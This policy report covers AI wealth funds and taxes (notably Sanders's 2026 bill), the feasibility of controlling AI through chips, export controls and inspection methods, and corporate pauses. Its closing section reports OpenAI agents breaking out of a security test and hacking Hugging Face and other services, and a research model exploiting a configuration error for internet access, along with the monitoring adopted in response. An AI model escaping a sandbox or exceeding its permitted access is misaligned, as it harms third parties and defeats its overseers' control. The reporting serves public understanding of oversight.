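Revenue from a tax on each token that a model processes (the last row) shrinks as a share of national income, even though this seems the most direct way to tax AI. The reason is that software is easier to copy than chips. Suppose a country earns 100, of which 60 goes to workers, 30 to owners of physical capital and 10 to owners of AI software. A 30% tax on the software income raises 3% of national income. After full automation, the country might earn 1,000, with 10 going to workers, 970 to owners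 of physical capital and 20 to owners of software. The same tax would then raise only 0.6% of national income, while a 30% tax on income from physical capital would raise 29%.

This result depends on software becoming cheap. A monopolist could keep the price high, and a tax on AI use would then continue to raise money. The model gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

A 100% tax on capital income would distribute income just as equal ownership would. But the owners would still hold the assets, so they would have a reason and the means to lobby against the tax or hide their income. The survey therefore slightly favours shares over taxes, though it predicts that both would work better if countries cooperated.

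### The Sanders bill

The most detailed plan for public ownership is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each would have to give the Treasury enough newly issued shares for the government to own half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public wealth fund and receive nothing in return. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

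According to a summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with other businesses would also have to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days, which is very little time to divide a company like Amazon or Google.

Under Sanders's levy, companies would owe the fund more shares whenever they issued new ones, even to their own employees, although he calls it a one-time tax. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company then raises $20 billion from investors. The company is now worth $120 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $60 billion. The new investors hold $20 billion, and the earlier private owners have $40 billion instead of $50 billion. In effect, half the money raised has gone to the fund. The original levy takes value that already exists, so it need not discourage investment if people believe the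 government won't repeat it. The rule on new shares would discourage companies from selling shares to pay for chips and data centres, though they could still borrow the money.

Seven commissioners serving five-year terms would manage the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's approval, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House provide. No more than four could belong to one party, but the minority party would submit no list. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020.

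The commissioners would cast the fund's votes and elect as many of each company's directors as those votes allowed. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months. With half the votes, it could block most decisions, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass its own proposals. A founder who had 60% of a company's votes would be left with 30%.

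By this report's definitions, the bill is closer to a socialist outcome than ordinary redistribution is, because the public would gain a large share of control as well as income. Voters could influence the commission only by electing the president and Congress.

### Would it pay $1,000 a person?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. But the money is also meant for health care, education, housing and the environment, and Congress would have to approve the spending.

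It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares. If the fund kept them all, the companies would need to pay dividends worth 5% of their value. Other shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the total would be $700 billion a year, roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2025. Anthropic would have to pay about $55 billion of this at its November share price, but its adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion. The commissioners could sell shares instead, but the fund would lose votes and future income.

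A living income of $16,000 a year for each person would require a much larger fund. At 5%, it would need $320,000 per person, or about $109 trillion in total. That is more than 15 times Sanders's estimate and more than the value of all shares on American stock exchanges. A $7 trillion fund growing by 10% a year after inflation and payouts would take about 29 years to reach that size.

### What companies and founders have offered

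OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* also recommends a wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Anthropic has listed national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments could consider. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send people a "universal HIGH INCOME" but, in the statement quoted in the bill, does not say who would pay for it.

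According to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026), a June 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund called for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, while Anthropic stayed out. In July 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reports of talks about a 5% stake. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of its value each year would give each American about $7 a year.

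In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman himself proposed much more than a single 5% transfer from one company. He suggested that every large company hand over shares worth 2.5% of its value each year, and that adult citizens receive the proceeds. For that one company, the 5% transfer would equal about two years of the levy.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for progressive taxation in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned other billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would eventually get a badly designed one. He and Anthropic's other founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $112 billion at the November share price. That money could do a lot of good if it went to malaria prevention, for example, but the founders would choose the causes and nobody could force them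 to pay. Some other billionaires have been slow to keep similar promises. A 2025 study by the Institute for Policy Studies found that most of the Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, a promise to donate at least half their wealth, were still billionaires, and that as a group they were much richer than when they signed.

| Method | Assumptions | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
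| Reported OpenAI stake | 5% of a $1 trillion company, with 5% of the stake paid out to Americans | $7 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion invested, with 5% paid out to Americans | $16 |
| Equal share of computing power | 20 million chips at $2 an hour, shared by everyone on Earth | $43 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion, with 5% paid out to Americans | $1,020 |
| Taxes on the whole economy | 18% of American output, paid out equally | $16,000 |

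Critics on the left complain that technology leaders want to share the returns from AI with the public while keeping ownership. The complaint applies to most of these offers, since a 5% stake or a basic income leaves the same people in charge. The smaller offers would also share only a tiny part of the returns. A modest fund may be easier to establish, but it would grow only if somebody kept adding shares or the companies became far more valuable. If the companies became more valuable, the founders' own holdings would grow too.

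### What was law by December 2026?

No federal law gave Americans a payment or shares from AI companies. Mollenkamp (2026) noted in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders can reintroduce it under the Democratic majority, but President Trump could veto it.

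Trump has been taking government stakes in companies without new laws. By December the government had acquired shares or similar rights in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of support it had already promised into 9.9% of the company. Its role is passive, with no board seat, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

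The Intel investment has been very profitable on paper. According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, the shares were worth $36 billion in April 2026, a gain of $27 billion. Trump claimed a gain of about $60 billion in September, which would mean the stake had nearly doubled in value in five months. Even $60 billion would be only about $175 per American, and no law requires the government to pay them any of it.

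In the same September interview, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers. Asked about taking shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. In December Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia but had not raised it with the company, and the government had not acted on any of these ideas.

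The nearest thing to universal basic capital in American law is a programme created by a tax law of July 2025. It gives $1,000 to each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, in an account that invests in American shares until the child turns 18. The programme isn't specifically about AI, but seven large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, so about $330 of a typical account would be in them. At a return of 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18.

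### What made Alaska's and Norway's funds last

Alaskans created their Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's oil royalties go into the fund, and politicians can't spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution again. Since 1982 the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend, which gives them a reason to defend it. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services.

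The dividend has been less secure than the fund. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's highest court upheld the cut because the legislature has to approve the money each year. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025. The fund now holds about $120,000 per resident, so a 5% payout would be about $6,000 each, but the state now spends most of what it withdraws on government services. Sanders's fund would have the same weakness, since Congress would decide each year how much to pay and what to spend it on.

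Norway puts its oil money into a fund that invests only abroad and pays no personal dividends. Governments have mostly followed a rule that they may spend only the fund's expected return, currently about 3% a year, on the national budget. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) puts the fund at more than $390,000 per citizen. It is one of the few public funds large enough to pay everyone in the country a living income, at least for a while. But Norway needed decades of oil revenue to build it, and has fewer people than New York City.

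Both places put the money in the fund before politicians got used to spending it, and both limited withdrawals. Norway also spread its risk by exchanging one product, oil, for shares in thousands of companies. Sanders's fund would hold shares in one industry, and selling them to buy shares in other industries would mean giving up control.

Zuckerman notes that economists on both the left and the right have warned against an American fund because the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to invest. This is a good objection to buying shares, but it doesn't apply to Sanders's bill, which would take them as a tax.

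### Would the government protect its investment?

A government that owns shares in AI companies profits when they do, so it may be slower to regulate them. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want a wealth fund partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* raises the concern that taxpayers would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset" whose success depends on unpopular data centres and lost jobs. In a CBS News interview, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

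Supporters can reply that the government already profits from AI through corporate taxes, and that Sanders's commissioners would have duties besides making money. These replies partly answer the objection, but a half share would give the government a much larger financial interest than a 21% tax on profits does. If voters came to rely on their yearly $1,000, they too might resist safety rules that lowered it. Norway reduces this conflict of interest by keeping its fund out of Norwegian companies. The United States could not easily do the same, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

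A passive stake like the one in Intel avoids some of the conflict but gives the public no say in what the company builds. Voting rights would provide one, but they would also give whichever party controls Washington a reason to take over the commission.

### What if AI shares fall?

Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and its payments would shrink. If the fund lost 47.5% of its value, as Nvidia's shares did in autumn 2026, and did not recover, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,020 to $540. The bill would base payments on an average of monthly values, which would slow the drop in payments but not prevent it.

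A better reply is that such a fund works as insurance, which Growiec and colleagues list as an advantage of universal basic capital. Payments are large if AI replaces workers, because AI companies are then probably valuable, and small if AI disappoints and most people still have jobs.

The insurance could fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept developers' profits low. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the four AI companies together earn only $400 billion a year in profit. Half of that would give each American about $585 a year. Customers would gain from low prices, but anyone who lost their salary would need far more. A fund would be safer if it also owned factories, land and the companies that use AI. Sanders's bill covers chips, data centres and robots, but not an insurance company that replaces its staff with AI.

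The Center Square, a news service, quoted other critics who warned that companies would move abroad and that American AI companies would be at a disadvantage. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That might stop Anthropic from moving its headquarters to Singapore, but not an entrepreneur from starting a new AI company there.

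### Countries without AI companies

Every American plan described here would pay only Americans. Kenyans and Filipinos would receive nothing, even if AI had replaced their jobs and been trained on their writing. Inequality statistics can also hide the problem. Growiec and colleagues point out that a country may look more equal when the richest owners of its machines live abroad, even though its people are poorer overall.

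One remedy in the survey would base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in each country instead of where it is headquartered. If an AI company sold $1 billion of services a year in the Philippines and owed 5% of that to a Philippine fund, the country would receive $50 million annually. The government could collect the money from local customers' payments even if the company had no office there.

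A small country would need to withstand pressure from the company's home government. Canada planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it the night before the money was due.

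## Is it technically too late to control AI development from the top?

Taxes and public funds can share the income from AI, but they don't determine which systems companies build. To control that, a government has to find where companies train large models, check what each training run involves and stop the runs it has forbidden. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to do this if they later want to. (Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence. He is not the Barnett who runs Mechanize.) He thinks governments can still keep this option open, but that they could lose that chance without clear warning.

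### Why control starts with chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and chips to supply computing power. People can copy data and algorithms quickly and store them almost anywhere, but chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. In their Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore consider chips easier to control than the other two inputs.

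Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project tracks the largest sites using satellite images and permits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few such places. Nearly all new advanced chips come from TSMC's factories, which makes them easier to track than chips already sold.

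A government has its best chance of controlling a model before it exists, because restraining the use of a finished model is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Deleting a dangerous model might not reassure anyone either. Barnett points out that training creates many copies on many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

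### Models that nobody can recall

The simplest argument that control has come too late is that anyone can already download very capable models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap using an index that combines many tests of ability.

Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But even eight months is a short time for a government to prepare for a new ability that anyone can use.

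Some of these abilities are dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Because the model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it.

A government could still forbid companies from publishing the weights of future models. It would need other countries to do the same, since many of the best open-weight models come from China.

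### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A ban on publishing weights would not stop other developers from training equally capable models of their own, and this gets cheaper every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They used 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 tests, to give each model a single number for its capability, *C*. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

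*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing smaller and larger models that the same company had trained in the same way. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* stays the same, that rise lets log *F* fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

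This estimate is very uncertain, because *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Estimates from the individual families range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of twofold to sixfold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several estimates of around threefold.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If that number falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will be 10²⁶/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The table shows the number after three years, and how long the training would take on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of an H100.

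| Yearly fall in the requirement | Compute needed after three years | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 4 months | 198 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 7 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 hours | 11 months |

In practice, chips run at less than half their top speed during training, so these times would be two or three times as long. The last column matters because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. After three years, 16 H100s would still be far too few at the slower rate but nearly enough at the faster one.

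Actual models show the same trend. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model scores 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations to train and scores 146.

A government can lower its threshold as methods improve, but each reduction brings more universities and small companies under supervision, making it more expensive and intrusive. Barnett says control through chips would probably no longer be feasible if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

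### Training at several sites

Developers can also spread a training run over several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, from decentralised training, in which independent groups pool their chips without a central coordinator.

Distributed training is becoming practical for very large models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that trains models across distant data centres with less data passing between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites, linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Companies and governments have ordinary reasons to want this, such as too little electricity at any one site. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey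 and Negele, 2026) considers distributed training as a way for Europe to combine its computing power.

But spreading a run over 23 sites does little to hide it. The sites would use more than 400 megawatts each on average, so satellites could still see all of them. A government would also need to notice that the sites were working together, which is harder than finding one enormous building but much easier than finding thousands of small ones.

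Training over the ordinary internet would be a more serious problem, but it is far behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the largest models groups had trained this way took about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4, and notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this gap. But the gap does not keep a given level of capability out of reach for long. If the compute needed to reach that level falls three- to sixfold a year, a group with 1,000 times less compute than today's frontier could match today's best models in about four to six years without acquiring more chips.

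Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that training across many sites will soon work nearly as well as training in one, so they design their rules to cover small data centres too.

### Does the next frontier still need huge data centres?

People who think control is still possible can point out that the newest models have needed more compute even as older abilities have come to need less. The compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would be followed three years later by one of 1.25 × 10²⁸. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end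 of 2027.

Governments may still be able to control the development of new AI capabilities after losing control of any given one. Abilities like GPT-4's have spread too widely for any government to withdraw, but the training runs that produce new abilities still take place in buildings that everyone can see.

Whether that is enough depends on what a government fears. If it wants to prevent one company or country from getting far ahead of the others, it needs to control the frontier. If it is worried about a particular ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, controlling the frontier only delays the spread of that ability. A delay of a few years could still be very useful if governments use it to develop vaccines and improve computer security.

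Some recent progress weakens the claim that advancing the frontier requires ever more compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In its data, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within one point of Grok 4's score five months later, with less than a hundredth as many operations. However, Epoch calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and estimates for a final training run leave out earlier experiments.

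Those experiments are one reason large data centres may stay important even if final runs become smaller. A company with more chips can try more ideas and test them on larger models. DeepSeek also had the advantage of following others.

A limit on training compute would slow progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 a year even if training compute had not grown. By this estimate, progress would continue at a little over half its usual speed if the size of training runs were frozen. It would slow more if developers need more and more chips to discover better methods.

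This is why Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, also wants to restrict research on better training methods. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett points out that so few people can currently advance the frontier that others might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. Their absence would no longer be a warning sign if AI systems could do the research themselves.

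### Compute spent when a model runs

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this extra reasoning, and compute for training and compute for running a model are partly interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by training it with ten to a hundred times as much compute.

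If dangerous results take a lot of computing power, people can produce them only in large data centres, which governments would already be monitoring. This is probably true of a project that runs thousands of AI agents for months. The argument is less reassuring when one person needs only a single harmful answer from a downloaded model.

Monitoring the use of models also raises harder questions than monitoring training. Inspectors might have to tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons project without reading everyone's conversations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds almost no research on governing the compute used to run models.

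### What export controls have achieved

American export controls are the largest real-world test of controlling AI through chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls limit who can get the chips but not what American companies build with them, so they test only part of what full control would require.

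Export controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers. The researcher Kyle Chan testified to a House of Representatives committee that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more. He attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI companies to both limited capital and export controls.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China responded to the shortage by concentrating on cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the leading ones, and on getting people to use them. If that is right, a policy meant to keep advanced AI from some countries helped make it available to everyone.

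The Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, also estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This uncertainty is a problem for a government that needs to know where the chips are. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that several federal agencies wanted to list Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips, as a suspected smuggler, though the allegation is unproven.

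China is meanwhile building its own chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Chinese factories still can't buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, which limits both the number and the quality of the chips they can make. American export rules do little to restrict these chips once they exist, but they could still be counted under a treaty that included China.

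In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Orders stayed low, at least partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying. China seems willing to accept less computing power for now to depend less on the United States. If that strategy works, the United States will have less influence over China's AI development.

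### The rule on overseas data centres

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. In January 2025, guests on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from the policy podcast ChinaTalk, said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had become a leading customer of several cloud companies. Malaysia, where Chinese companies rented much of their capacity, had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

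The Commerce Department released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026. Earlier controls required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule also requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

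The rule closes some gaps. It counts the chips in linked data centres together, and if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts serving a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly.

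Even this fairly strict limit could become less effective as the computation needed for a given capability falls. At full speed, 750 H100s could perform the 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 in about two months, or perhaps five in practice. The government will probably have to lower the limit within a few years to preserve its current effect.

There is no evidence yet of how well the rule works. It was due to take effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days from that date to get a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case, so a lenient government could approve most of them. Governments can also give up controls for other reasons. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes how the United States suspended a rule on subsidiaries of restricted companies after trade talks with China.

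### How inspectors could check a data centre

Export controls affect where chips go. To control how people use them, a government also needs to see what is happening inside data centres, or trust someone who can. Many existing rules rely on companies to report on themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says this is no substitute for outside checks. Verifying an agreement between rivals is even harder, because each side wants proof that the other is complying but doesn't want to reveal its own models and data.

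*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six verification methods that could be used to check one another.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential checking | Needs research, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
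| Network devices | Trusted devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, but owners could add some versions to existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research, but owners could add the sensors to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Nearly ready |
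| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Nearly ready |
| Intelligence agencies | Each country investigates the others | Already possible |

The power-meter method works like a financial audit. Suppose a data centre declares that it spent a month answering customers' requests. Inspectors rerun a sample of this work on their own chips to check the results, and estimate how much computing all the declared work needed. If that is only 70% of the computing estimated from the sensor readings, the operator has to account for the other 30%.

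Much of this technology is still in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in a single H200 chip as it trained models, ran them and did unrelated work. In some of the recordings, someone had hidden training inside declared use. A real data centre may have 100,000 chips and an operator with the resources of a state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that goes into and out of a group of chips, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

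The methods that rely on people are much closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme fails if the few people who know about a violation are too loyal or frightened to report it. Baker and colleagues think governments could use these methods with little preparation, but that determined states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

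### Crude control now or precise control later

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is very strict, since DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and more precise checks built into the chips would come later.

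Harack and colleagues seem to disagree, because they judge that rules on computing in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The two groups differ mostly in what they expect governments to tolerate. The MIRI treaty accepts much more intrusion, while their Oxford report assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and won't let foreign inspectors see it. The report therefore relies on special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified site that can check data without revealing it.

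An even cruder method, which needs no new technology, is for governments to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that no power is reaching them. Barnett regards this as a last resort because it would end all the useful work those chips do. Better verification would mainly let countries forbid dangerous training without giving up the chips' other uses.

The more precise tools may not arrive in time for today's frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most important mechanisms need one and a half to four years of research and development before anyone installs them. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need only 10²⁴, the level of MIRI's proposed ban, after 4.2 years. It would fall below 10²², where monitoring begins, after about eight years. If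 the requirement fell sixfold a year, it would reach those levels after 2.6 and about five years.

Verification may also get harder as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand an opponent with highly capable AI. In Barnett's judgement, governments could recover from failed monitoring or a refusal to allow inspections, but they would struggle to gather up chips that had spread widely, and could almost never undo a discovery about training methods or the release of a dangerous model.

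The American government needs none of this technology to restrain companies on its own territory, where most of the world's largest AI data centres are. It could pass a law, send inspectors and fine or close a company that disobeyed. But foreign developers would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they expect that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

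## What has happened when companies and governments tried to restrain AI?

Governments could probably still find and stop the largest training runs, but so far they have mostly let the companies decide whether to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their own work, usually for days or weeks after something went wrong. Governments have passed disclosure laws and begun to talk to one another.

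### Requests and promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter was published. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained at roughly GPT-4's scale.

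Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy said it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies made a similar pledge for extreme cases. But Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and did so in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This weakened the promise a great deal, because a company is most tempted to take risks when rivals are close behind.

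The usual argument for such a change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one will take its place. A simple example with two equally matched companies shows the problem. The numbers in it stand for everything a company cares about, including safety.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| A company that pauses gets | 8 | 2 |
| A company that continues gets | 10 | 5 |

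Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both paused. A penalty of more than 3 for continuing would solve the problem, but a promise that a company can withdraw carries no such penalty.

An accident can have the same effect as a penalty. If a company expects that continuing would cost it 4 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, it will pause even if its rival doesn't, and resume once it has fixed the fault. This is roughly what happened in the summer of 2026.

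### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped using its frontier models in research that let them execute code or reach the internet, but resumed some of this work fairly quickly. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

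OpenAI had another reason to slow down when it concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level defined as critical in its own rules. It still began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September, with restrictions on its use for hacking.

Some changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI now monitors the most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, which takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security limit, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company can change its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, whenever it likes, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite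 was under way.

These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October.

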